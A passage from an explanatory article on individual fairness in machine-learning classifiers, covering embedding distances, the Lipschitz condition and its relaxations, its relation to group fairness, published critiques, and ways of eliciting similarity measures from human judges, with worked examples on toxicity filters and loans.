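# Measuring classifier bias by whether similar inputs receive similar outputs

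## What it means to treat similar inputs unequally

A classifier assigns an input to a category. A bank's classifier sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse, and a forum's toxicity filter sorts comments into acceptable and abusive. Critics who call such a system biased usually compare groups, for instance by asking whether the filter removes more comments by one community than by another. They can also compare individual inputs. If two comments mean nearly the same thing and the filter removes only one, then either some difference between them justifies this or the filter has treated similar comments unequally.

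The principle "treat like cases as like" goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes it as generally accepted. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned it into a requirement that classifiers give similar outcomes to individuals who are similar with respect to the task. Researchers call this individual fairness. Most of the difficulty is in defining "similar". For text, researchers usually measure similarity by the distance between two embeddings.

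### From a comment to a decision

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an input. In a typical text classifier, a neural network such as BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, takes in the comment in word-sized pieces and computes several hundred numbers from them. Training adjusts the network so that texts with related content tend to get similar lists. A final layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. That figure is the score. The decision comes from comparing the score with a cut-off, a rule that Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write in this form:

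f(x) = 1 if and only if h(x) ≥ threshold

Here h(x) is the score of input x, and f(x) is the decision, where 1 means "toxic". Some classifiers lack the final layer. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) describes two such designs. One is a language model that predicts a token standing for the category, and the other is a model that computes how probable the comment would be under each category. Both still produce a probability for each category, so an operator can apply a cut-off in the same way.

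Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the score reflects neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among the people who labelled the training data, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of readers would object. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum. Researchers still turned them into yes-or-no labels with cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the choice. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service stays active until December 31, 2026. Current alternatives include OpenAI's moderation endpoint and open-weight models such as Llama Guard, for which the operator defines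 forbidden content in a prompt.

### How far apart two texts lie

An embedding is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in space. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, applies two common distance measures to human-written, machine-written and paraphrased passages. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position in the two lists. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings' directions, so it is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at a right angle.

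The arithmetic is the same for vectors of two numbers as for vectors of several hundred. Let u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), which both have length 5.

Straight-line distance: √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Cosine distance: 1 − (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04

The vector w = (6, 8) points the same way as u but is twice as long. Its cosine distance from u is 0 and its straight-line distance is 5. So u's nearest neighbour is w by cosine distance but v by straight-line distance, and a figure like "0.05 apart" is incomplete unless the auditor names the distance rule.

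The auditor also has to name the embedding model, because a distance of 0.05 is near or far only in relation to the other distances that the same model produces. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives distances between professions in the embedding space of a BERT model, where each profession is the average of up to 300 biographies. Among 160 pairs of a typically male and a typically female profession, the closest were attorney and paralegal, at 0.0094, and the farthest apart were rapper and nurse, at 0.1489. In that space, 0.05 is a moderate distance between two different jobs. Averages probably lie closer together than single texts do, so these figures don't carry over to comments.

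The distance can also come from a model other than the classifier. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents software that checks a running classifier for close inputs with distant outputs, and it uses a separate model to measure closeness in meaning. This is useful because a classifier computes its score from its own embedding. If that embedding places two comments far apart for a bad reason, a distance measured there will make the unequal scores look justified.

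### The argument and where it can fail

In an invented example, a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 receives the comments "We met a Christian couple at the school fair" and "We met a Muslim couple at the school fair". A separate model puts the cosine distance between them at 0.05, compared with typically 0.4 for two random comments on the same forum. The filter scores the first comment 0.20 and keeps it, but scores the second 0.70 and removes it. It could be accused of bias because it treats two such similar comments differently.

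1. The two comments are close in meaning.
2. The outputs are far apart.
3. No difference relevant to toxicity explains the gap.
4. So the filter treats like cases unequally.

Hartmann and colleagues recall that when Jigsaw first evaluated its own classifier, the classifier labeled the harmless statement "I am a gay man" as toxic only because the statement mentioned an identity.

The conclusion is about a comparison, so it differs from saying that the filter got a comment wrong. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, illustrate this with a university applicant who is rejected and later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The later success suggests that the first university misjudged the applicant, but the complaint of unfairness is much stronger if the applicant can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

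Comparing two outputs does not show which one is wrong. In the school-fair case, it is clearly the high score. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive word 0.97 in English and the same insult 0.10 in Hindi, where the low score is the mistake. Ben-David and colleagues consider it a defect that the original definition does not identify who is worse off, and think any useful notion of individual fairness should.

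An auditor must also decide whether "output" means the score or the decision. At a cut-off of 0.5, nearly equal scores such as 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, while scores as far apart as 0.05 and 0.45 lead to the same one. The school-fair comments differ in both score and decision, but with a cut-off of 0.8 both would stay up and only their scores would differ.

One weakness of the argument is that the distance may be wrong. Embedding distance is only one similarity measure, or rule for how alike two inputs are for the decision at hand, and it can place a sentence close to its negation. Choosing a better rule is only partly a technical matter. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", which people understand differently in different contexts and can measure only in part. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying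 the measure was among the hardest parts of their framework. They proposed keeping it public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

Even if the distance is fair enough, the remaining difference may be relevant. "Children should not vote" and "Women should not vote" differ by one word, but a filter that scores them far apart is working correctly, because the first describes the law in most countries and the second would strip half the adult population of a right. An auditor cannot learn from "treat like cases alike" that this swap matters and the one at the school fair does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle empty until someone settles which features make cases equal, and Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, raises the same objection to its use in machine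 learning. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness, partly because it depends on prior moral judgments. With text, relevant facts may also lie outside the input. A slur that members of a group use among themselves is a different case from the same slur used by a hostile stranger, but a filter that receives only the words must give both the same score.

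Finally, the gap may be noise that doesn't consistently disadvantage any particular group. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 classifiers and varied the computing conditions while keeping each model and each text fixed. At reduced numerical precision, changing only the batch shape, which depends on how many texts are processed together, moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one category to another. That worst case is larger than the gap of 0.50 between the two school-fair comments, though at full precision the same change altered no labels. Such instability is a flaw in a filter, but it could mean that the comment about the Christian couple might get the 0.70 on another run. Distinguishing it from bias against a group takes more than one pair of comments.

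### Individual and group fairness

Group fairness is the requirement that some statistic be equal across groups of people. The statistic may be an error rate, or simply the share of inputs that the classifier flags, in which case the condition is

|P(f = 1 | group A) − P(f = 1 | group B)| ≤ ε

for some small ε. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) puts the contrast in terms of what each definition constrains: individual definitions bind on specific pairs, and group definitions on a quantity averaged over groups. An average can come out even when the pairs do not. Suppose an auditor writes four matched pairs, each consisting of two comments that are alike in everything that should matter and differ only in whether they mention group A or group B.

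| Comment | Score, group A | Score, group B | Is it abusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a neighbour | 0.20 | 0.70 | No |
| About a colleague | 0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| About a recipe | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| A threat | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter flags two of the four comments about each group. In each group, it wrongly flags one of the three harmless comments, so the false-positive rates match, as do the average scores. Yet the filter removes a comment that mentions a neighbour from group B and leaves up the same comment about a neighbour from group A. Dwork and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a firm that knows auditors count its interviews can invite enough minority candidates to pass the audit but deliberately choose the weaker ones.

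A classifier can also satisfy individual fairness while giving most of a minority a worse outcome. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, a similarity measure based on something like credit score splits a population into two clusters, and people in the lower cluster see a worse loan offer. Nine-tenths of a small minority fall into the lower cluster, compared with one-tenth of everyone else. Individual fairness holds because everyone gets the same offer as the people close to them.

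Binns doubts that such cases reveal two rival principles. If an admissions panel believes that adversity lowers one group's test scores by 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from the other. The definition of "similar" then accounts for the concern about groups. This seems right as far as it goes, but people can still dispute the 100-point adjustment.

The two kinds of claim also need different amounts of evidence. Ben-David and colleagues observe that two inputs are enough to demonstrate a breach of individual fairness. A claim about groups needs a sample, often a large one. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a system that identified whom a pronoun refers to and was 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. On cautious assumptions, an auditor would need more than 11,903 examples to call the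 system biased with 95 per cent confidence, about 3.8 times the size of the largest suitable dataset at the time.

### Bias in embeddings is a separate subject

Researchers also study whether embeddings themselves contain stereotypes, for instance whether "nurse" lies nearer to "woman" than to "man". This section is about what a classifier does with an input, and Ethayarajh warns against inferring one from the other, since a classifier can be maximally biased when its embeddings are minimally biased, and the reverse can happen too. This is possible because the score also depends on the weights in the final layer. If two embeddings differ by only 0.02 at a single position, and the weight at that position is about 112, that difference can move a score from 0.20 to 0.70. If the weight were zero, even a strong stereotype stored at that position would not change the score.

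## The Lipschitz condition and what it permits

To check whether a classifier treats similar inputs similarly, an auditor needs a limit on how far apart two outputs can be. Dwork and colleagues set that limit at the distance between the inputs. Two people who are nearly alike for the purpose of lending must therefore have nearly the same chance of a loan, though the condition allows large differences in that chance between people who are very different.

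### The definition

In this framework, a classifier gives each individual x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, such as a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and a 40 per cent chance of rejection. A random draw then settles what happens. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two individuals and D the distance between two distributions. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if

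D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

The name comes from the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz if the distance between two of its outputs never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, and here that multiple is 1.

The simplest choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across the outcomes:

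D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose a forum's filter can keep, hide or remove a comment. If the chances of these outcomes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one comment and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for another, they differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2. With only two outcomes, it equals the difference between the chances of acceptance. Fleisher imagines two college applicants with almost the same record, one from a less wealthy family, and a similarity measure that ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. If the classifier gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, the gap of 0.2 is twenty times the 0.01 that the Lipschitz condition allows.

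Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the distances between individuals need a matching scale, close to 0 for people who are alike and close to 1 for people who are very different. Dwork and colleagues also propose a D that doesn't need this scale, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. It is stricter about rare outcomes. If a filter removes one harmless comment with probability 0.01 and a similar one with probability 0.05, the total variation distance is only 0.04, but the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. With this D, the condition generalises differential privacy, a guarantee that the answers released from a database barely depend on any one person's record.

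### The least costly fair classifier

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given set of distances. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among them to the firm that uses the classifier. The firm states a loss L(x, a), which is what it costs the firm to give outcome a to individual x. Writing Mₓ(a) for the probability that x gets outcome a, the task is to

minimise the average, over all x, of Σ Mₓ(a) · L(x, a)

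while keeping every pair within its limit and making each individual's probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear program, meaning that the unknowns are only ever multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. A yes-or-no decision about 1,000 applicants has 1,000 unknown acceptance probabilities and 499,500 pairs, each of which sets a limit.

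The smallest case has two applicants. A bank wants the first and does not want the second, and they are 0.2 apart. Let p and q be their chances of acceptance. If the bank loses 1 unit by rejecting the first and 1 unit by accepting the second, its expected loss is

(1 − p) + q = 1 − (p − q).

Without the condition, the bank would set p = 1 and q = 0 and lose nothing. The condition caps p − q at 0.2, so the bank loses at least 0.8. It can achieve that minimum with p and q at 0.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.4, or 1 and 0.8. If accepting the second applicant instead costs 3 units, because such loans tend to go unpaid, then with p = q + 0.2 the loss becomes 0.8 + 2q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the bank gives the applicant it wants a one-in-five chance and the other none. The bank's costs therefore determine how high the applicants' chances are, within the limit that the condition places on the gap between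 them.

### Why a hard cut-off breaks the condition

An ordinary classifier accepts each applicant with probability 0 or 1, so when two applicants get different decisions, the total variation distance between their output distributions is 1. The Lipschitz condition allows this only if the applicants are also 1 apart, the maximum distance. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are usually much closer than that, so giving them different decisions with a cut-off of 0.5 usually violates the condition.

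Moving the cut-off doesn't make a deterministic classifier meet the condition. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) uses the fact that wherever such a classifier switches from one decision to the other, there are points on either side of the switch close enough to break the condition. If the inputs form a continuous range, the only deterministic classifiers that meet it are those that give everybody the same decision. The same difficulty arises in law. Fleisher cites an analysis by Johnson and Jordan in which the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, once expressed in terms of distances, forbids sharp age limits such as the one for driving.

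This is why Dwork and colleagues randomise. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* analyses one way to do it, which is to draw the cut-off at random. The operator picks a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and accepts everyone who scores at least that much. An applicant with a score of 0.6 is accepted 60 per cent of the time. Applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get different decisions only if the cut-off lands between them, which happens 2 per cent of the time. If the scores satisfy the condition, the acceptance probabilities do too. If the operator instead picks at random among ten fixed cut-offs, the chance of acceptance jumps by about 0.1 at each one, and the paper proves that some unfairness of this kind remains for any finite set of deterministic classifiers.

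Few forums would choose at random which comments to remove, but an auditor of a text filter can still apply the condition to the filter's score by treating it as a probability. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, warns that even when a score satisfies the condition, a decision made by comparing it with a fixed cut-off may not. Users see the decision, and a filter that passes such an audit can still keep one of two nearly identical comments and remove the other.

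### Looser versions

Cosine distances between comments don't come on the scale that the original condition needs. The two school-fair comments were 0.05 apart, with scores of 0.20 and 0.70, while random comments on that forum were typically 0.4 apart. Researchers have loosened the condition in several ways, and with some invented settings the versions give these limits for the pair:

| Version | Settings | Largest gap in score at distance 0.05 |
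|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.05 |
| Constant L | L = 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Radius and tolerance | radius 0.1, tolerance 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slack | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Slack with exceptions | slack 0.1, exceptions 1% | 0.15, except in 1% of pairs |

The actual gap of 0.50 exceeds every limit, and only the last version could excuse it.

The constant L multiplies the distance, so the outputs may differ by up to L · d(x, y). Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, count a model as fair if L is at most 1, which assumes that input and output distances are on comparable scales. They also point out that on a finite dataset every model satisfies the condition for some L, because L can be set to the largest ratio of output distance to input distance in the data. An auditor therefore has to fix L beforehand. The 2.5 in the table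 is 1 divided by 0.4, the typical distance between two random comments, so two such comments may get scores as different as 0 and 1.

A local version requires the condition to hold only in some neighbourhood around each input. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe it as easier to satisfy and to compute with, and it would suit an auditor who trusts small embedding distances more than large ones. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) also presents a local condition on pairs alongside the original.

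Gupta and colleagues use a radius and a tolerance:

if d(x, y) ≤ radius, then the outputs differ by at most the tolerance.

Gupta and colleagues show that three properties can be written as a Lipschitz condition. In adversarial robustness, the distance is between the pixels of two images. In semantic robustness, it is between embeddings of the inputs, computed by a separate model. In individual fairness, the inputs describe people. Because the inequality is the same in each case, a filter that violates it for two close embeddings has failed a test of semantic robustness, but whether the filter has also been unfair depends on what the distance measures and on who is affected by the difference in outputs. Gupta and colleagues add that a guarantee over all possible inputs is hard to give near the boundary between two classes.

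The form with two thresholds and the form with a constant L are not equivalent, although *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, presents them as if they were. A classifier that satisfies the condition with L = 2 also passes the threshold test with a radius of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2, but a classifier can pass that test without satisfying the condition. It could score two comments 0.001 apart at 0.20 and 0.35, although L = 2 would allow a score gap of only 0.002. It could also score two comments 0.11 apart at 0 and 1, because they fall outside the radius.

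The same review treats a counterfactual version as a special case. This version compares a person only with a copy of that person whose protected attribute, such as sex or race, has changed. For text, the equivalent is an identity swap, which replaces a mention of one social group with a mention of another. Fleisher objects to requiring equal results for all such pairs, because that would also count deliberate corrections like affirmative action as unfair.

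### Allowing slack and exceptions

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, add a small slack τ to the limit:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) + τ

Metric multifairness is meant to be a version of the condition that a developer can enforce after asking experts about only a small sample of pairs. No such sample can protect every pair, so the requirement applies to averages. Given a collection of sets of pairs, it requires that, in each set, the average gap between the predictions f(x) and f(x′), which lie between −1 and 1, be no more than the average distance between x and x′ plus a tolerance τ.

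The strength of the guarantee then depends on which sets the collection contains. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, P and Q, in which P has better credit overall. If the only comparison is between all of P and all of Q, the average distance is large, and a lender may treat everybody in P better than everybody in Q, including unqualified people in P and qualified people in Q. A richer collection would contain a set that pairs the qualified members of both. Even then, the guarantee for any one pair is modest. If the pairs in a set are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.03, the difference between a pair's outputs is guaranteed to exceed the pair's distance by no more than 0.1 for at least half the pairs, and by no more than 0.5 for at least 90 per cent of them.

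Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, keep the comparison between single pairs and allow exceptions. A classifier h is approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

P( |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ) ≤ α

where γ is the slack and α the share of pairs that may break the limit. Setting α and γ to 0 brings back the original condition. The reason for the exceptions is practical. A classifier can satisfy the exact condition on every pair in a sample and still violate it in the population. Rothblum and Yona prove that the approximate version does carry over from a large enough sample, provided that the classifier comes from a class that isn't too flexible. They also construct a learning task for which a perfectly fair and accurate classifier exists but no efficient method can find one that is perfectly fair and better than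 guessing, under standard assumptions from cryptography. A method that aims at approximate fairness succeeds on the same task.

Allowing a fraction α of pairs to violate the condition can leave small groups unprotected, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge. Suppose α is 1 per cent and a group makes up 0.5 per cent of the population. Its members take part in just under 1 per cent of all pairs, so a classifier could treat every one of them unfairly in comparison with everybody else and still pass. This is a serious gap for a toxicity filter, because the groups an auditor worries about may appear in very few comments.

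### When the condition equalises group rates

Dwork and colleagues showed that when a classifier satisfies the original condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' acceptance rates is the earthmover distance between the groups, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Each group is like a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, spread over the space of individuals. The work needed to move some earth is its weight times the distance it travels, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

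This limits the gap because moving the earth pairs members of one group with members of the other. Within each pair, the chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between them, so the two group averages differ by at most the average distance moved. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if D is total variation distance and no two individuals are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the condition produces a gap as large as the earthmover distance.

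In their loan example, 90 per cent of a minority but 10 per cent of everyone else fell into the lower of two clusters. Making one group's distribution match the other's means moving 0.8 of its weight between the clusters. If the clusters are 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.8, and a lender may show the better offer to 10 per cent of the minority and 90 per cent of the rest. If they are 0.3 apart, the two groups' rates can differ by at most 24 percentage points. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the general rule that two groups with similar distributions of features can have individual and group fairness at once.

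If the groups are far apart and the whole minority is in the lower cluster, equal rates and the Lipschitz condition together force the lender to treat nearly everyone the same, whatever their credit. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which also uses randomised classifiers, has a similar problem, because strictly requiring equal rates can leave its optimisation without a solution. Dwork and colleagues propose guaranteeing equal rates while keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. Their method matches each minority member with members of the majority, so as to minimise the total distance, and gives that person the chances of their matches. Another option is to change the distances so that the two groups are close together.

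Leaving the gap alone is also risky, because a lender who dislikes the minority could replace the less attractive offer with an openly hostile message. Everyone in the lower cluster would see the same message, so the condition would hold, but the lender would drive away most of the minority and keep most of its other customers. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns more generally that enforcing individual fairness without looking at group outcomes could worsen disparities.

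### Unfair classifiers that pass

A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies the condition, because it gives everyone the same output. Fleisher uses this as a counterexample to the idea that fairness consists only of treating similar people similarly. Applicants who would have done well at college can rightly complain if the college rejects everyone. In another of Fleisher's examples, the designers of a score for the risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, but everyone looks more dangerous for no reason.

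Räz observes that neither case is necessarily discrimination, since neither has to disadvantage one group relative to another. But a uniform change can be used to target a group if the cut-off stays fixed. If many members of one group score just above the cut-off, lowering all scores slightly will exclude them.

A more surprising construction is what Räz calls a folding map, which reverses the order of the scores in a chosen interval. Take job applicants with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and fold between 0.5 and 0.8. The new score φ(s) is

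φ(s) = s, if s is below 0.5

φ(s) = 1 − s, if s is between 0.5 and 0.8

φ(s) = s − 0.6, if s is above 0.8.

| Old score | New score |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 |

The weakest of the five applicants now ranks first, but no two applicants' scores are further apart than before. The applicants who had 0.6 and 0.7 are still 0.1 apart, and the gap between those who had 0.7 and 0.9 has shrunk from 0.2 to zero. The change is like folding a strip of paper, which can bring two points closer together but cannot move them further apart. So if the old scores satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the new ones do too.

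Folding can also disadvantage a particular group. If one group has more of its members between 0.5 and 0.8 than another, and both have the same share above 0.8, the first group's average falls further. Räz describes a gentler trick, a local contraction, which gives everyone in an interval the same score and shifts the scores on either side inwards. If everyone in the interval gets its lowest score, the resulting gap between the group averages is half as large as with folding. A local contraction never puts a weaker applicant above a stronger one, so a check on the ranking would miss it, and Räz thinks it could arise by accident when somebody normalises scores.

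These manipulations work only when groups have different distributions of scores, and they also hurt members of other groups who score in the same range. If two groups have nearly the same distribution, a firm can do little to harm one while sparing the other.

How strict the condition is also depends on the choice of distance. If the distance between any two different individuals is 1, every classifier passes, since no two outputs can be more than 1 apart. If the distance between everyone is 0, only a classifier that treats everyone identically passes. Räz concludes that the condition rules out almost nothing when the description of each person is very detailed and the distance gives weight to the details that tell people apart. Similarly, if the distance between any two different comments is 1, a filter can give the "Christian" and "Muslim" versions of one sentence any scores and still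 pass.

### Fleisher's objections to the distance

Fleisher uses the rejected college applicants and the inflated risk scores to argue that similar treatment is at most a necessary part of fairness. Three further objections concern the distance.

Some researchers propose learning the distance between inputs from human judgments of similarity, but the people making those judgments may share biases. Averaging many judgments would cancel random errors, but not a prejudice that most of the judges hold. Fleisher therefore wants any such measure to be used alongside group statistics, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

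Another objection is that someone has to make moral judgments before a distance can be defined. Fleisher compares two universities. At the first, a classifier has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus holds black students back. At the second, the classifier has learned from a policy that adds points to black applicants' test scores, to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both use race in a way that serves the university's stated aim, and someone can define a distance under which each passes. Telling them apart takes a moral judgment that the Lipschitz condition doesn't contain. Fleisher considers the reply that a distance can still combine such judgments and help apply them, and finds it promising where a coherent distance exists. This reply seems enough for an audit, since an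 auditor with thousands of pairs of comments needs a consistent way to apply a standard and can do without a definition of fairness.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are equal. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot decide, though it clearly prefers Claire with the extra points to Claire without them. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that Bridget is at a distance of about 0 from both versions of Claire. But the two versions of Claire are a noticeable distance apart. This is impossible for a true distance, because the direct route between two points can never be longer than a detour through a third:

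d(Claire, Claire + 20) ≤ d(Claire, Bridget) + d(Bridget, Claire + 20).

The weak step is treating indecision as a distance of 0. People often find it hard to choose between two very different options, so a committee could place Bridget and Claire far apart while having no preference between them, and the inequality would then hold. This doesn't undermine Fleisher's broader point that any single number for the distance between a volunteer and a prizewinner implies a relative weight for community spirit and intellectual achievement, and there may be no correct weight. Toxicity filters may be easier in this respect, because comparing two comments that differ only in the group they mention requires no such weighting.

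### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

The earthmover result suggests that a designer must often choose between individual and group fairness. Binns argues instead that the choice is between two explanations of why groups differ, and that either explanation can support both kinds of measure.

Suppose a bank's records show that women repay loans less often than men. If the bank concludes that this is due to choices for which people are responsible, it can use raw repayment records as its measure of similarity, or require equal calibration, which means that a predicted chance of repayment comes true as often for women as for men. If it instead finds that its clerks allowed men more time to pay, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses, it can adjust women's records before comparing them with men's, or require equal approval rates. Using raw records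 conflicts with requiring equal approval rates because the two rest on opposite explanations of the repayment gap. Adjusted records conflict with equal calibration for the same reason, but in that case the individual measure corrects for injustice. Two group measures can also conflict, as researchers found with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites Binns's view and argues that correcting the data before training can overcome the conflict between individual and group fairness.

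This explains where many disputes come from, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. Once someone chooses the distances, the earthmover distance between the groups is fixed, and if it is large, the condition alone will not ensure equal rates. Adjusting the records helps only as far as it brings the groups closer together. The adjustment also relies on an average, so a correction for all women treats a woman whose clerk was lenient the same as one whose clerk was strict.

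Binns would accept this last point, and says that individual fairness is a kind of generalisation about groups, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result. In that respect it falls short of what lawyers call individualised justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own facts. Räz disagrees, arguing that if the record is detailed enough to identify each person, the condition can allow different treatment for everyone, and individual fairness becomes individualised. But by Räz's own argument, the condition then rules out almost nothing.

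### The condition as one requirement among several

Dwork and colleagues used the condition as a constraint and asked for the classifier with the lowest loss among those that satisfy it. Rothblum and Yona say that a constant classifier is perfectly fair in this sense, and that the problem becomes interesting only when accuracy matters too. Räz and Fleisher both recommend combining the condition with group measures, and Räz suggests that some uses also call for a rule that preserves the order of the scores.

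Together, these requirements address most of the counterexamples. Comparing predictions with later outcomes would expose the inflated risk scores. A rule about order excludes folding. A group measure would detect the hostile message to borrowers, and it would also detect a local contraction that lowers one group's average enough.

Accuracy gives applicants limited protection because the firm defines the loss. In the example with two applicants, when a bad loan cost three times as much as a missed good one, the fair policy with the lowest expected loss rejected the applicant the bank wanted four times out of five. A prejudiced firm can also write its prejudice into the loss. The condition then stops the firm from treating people who are close together differently, but the firm may still treat a distant cluster as badly as it likes.

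The combination also does little to guard against a bad distance. The classifier at Fleisher's first university is accurate, and it passes the similarity test under a distance that counts race as a relevant difference. Unequal admission rates would suggest a problem there, but the second university's policy might also produce unequal rates, and a reviewer could not tell from the rates alone which university was in the wrong. Fleisher concludes that a clear breach of similar treatment is evidence of unfairness, and that passing is evidence of fairness that other findings can override, but the strength of both kinds of evidence depends on the quality of the distance.

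## Choosing a similarity measure with human judgment

The Lipschitz condition limits the gap between two outputs based on the distance between their inputs, so someone must first decide how to measure that distance. People can do this by giving a general rule, by answering questions about particular examples, or through ratings they gave for another purpose. When people provide less information, an algorithm must infer more of the measure.

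### A rule from an authority

Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could publish a similarity measure. An auditor would then not need a survey, and a firm that disputed a finding would have to challenge a public rule. But Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) knew of no widely accepted measure for most tasks, and reported in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason.

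Writing such a rule is hard even for people who know what they want from it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of a recruiter who knows that programming-language researchers get fewer citations than equally good machine-learning researchers. The recruiter can use this knowledge to compare any two candidates, but a formula would need an exchange rate between the two fields' citations and similar rates for everything else on a CV. A rule for a toxicity filter would have to cover every sentence anyone might post. Most later work therefore collects judgments about examples and has a computer generalise from them.

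### Questions to an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who understands the task and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers numeric questions (how far apart are x and y, from 0 to 1?) and comparison questions (is a closer to b or to c?). Few people are used to putting numbers on similarity, so the method uses many comparison questions and few numeric ones.

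It starts by choosing one item r as a reference point. The arbiter's comparisons put all the other items in order of their distance from r, as in any sorting procedure. The arbiter then gives numeric distances for the first and last items in the list. If these differ by more than a chosen error α, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, every item in that stretch gets the same distance. The distance between any two items is then

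Dᵣ(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

Sorting 1,000 comments takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. The number of numeric questions grows only with 1/α or with the logarithm of the number of comments, whichever is larger. Asking directly for the distance between every pair of the 1,000 comments would take 499,500 numeric answers.

Suppose the arbiter places x at 0.1 from r and y at 0.4. The formula gives a distance of 0.3, and by the triangle inequality, the true distance is between 0.3 and 0.5. Apart from the rounding error α, the formula never overestimates the true distance, so a classifier that satisfies the formula also satisfies the arbiter's real distances. But the formula can be far too strict. It gives a distance of 0 for two comments that both lie 0.4 from r, though they may be 0.8 apart. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference points and keeping the largest distance they give.

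An auditor, by contrast, needs an upper bound on the true distance between x and y. If a filter's scores for x and y differ by 0.35, the gap exceeds the lower bound of 0.3 but may still be within the true distance, so it doesn't prove a violation. Only a gap above 0.5, the sum of the two distances from r, would certainly be a violation.

Ilvento's main results assume that all arbiters agree and that none of them has a change of mind, though a relaxed version allows small numeric errors and lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numeric questions and let the comparisons contain random mistakes. The probability that an expert judges i to be closer to k than to j is

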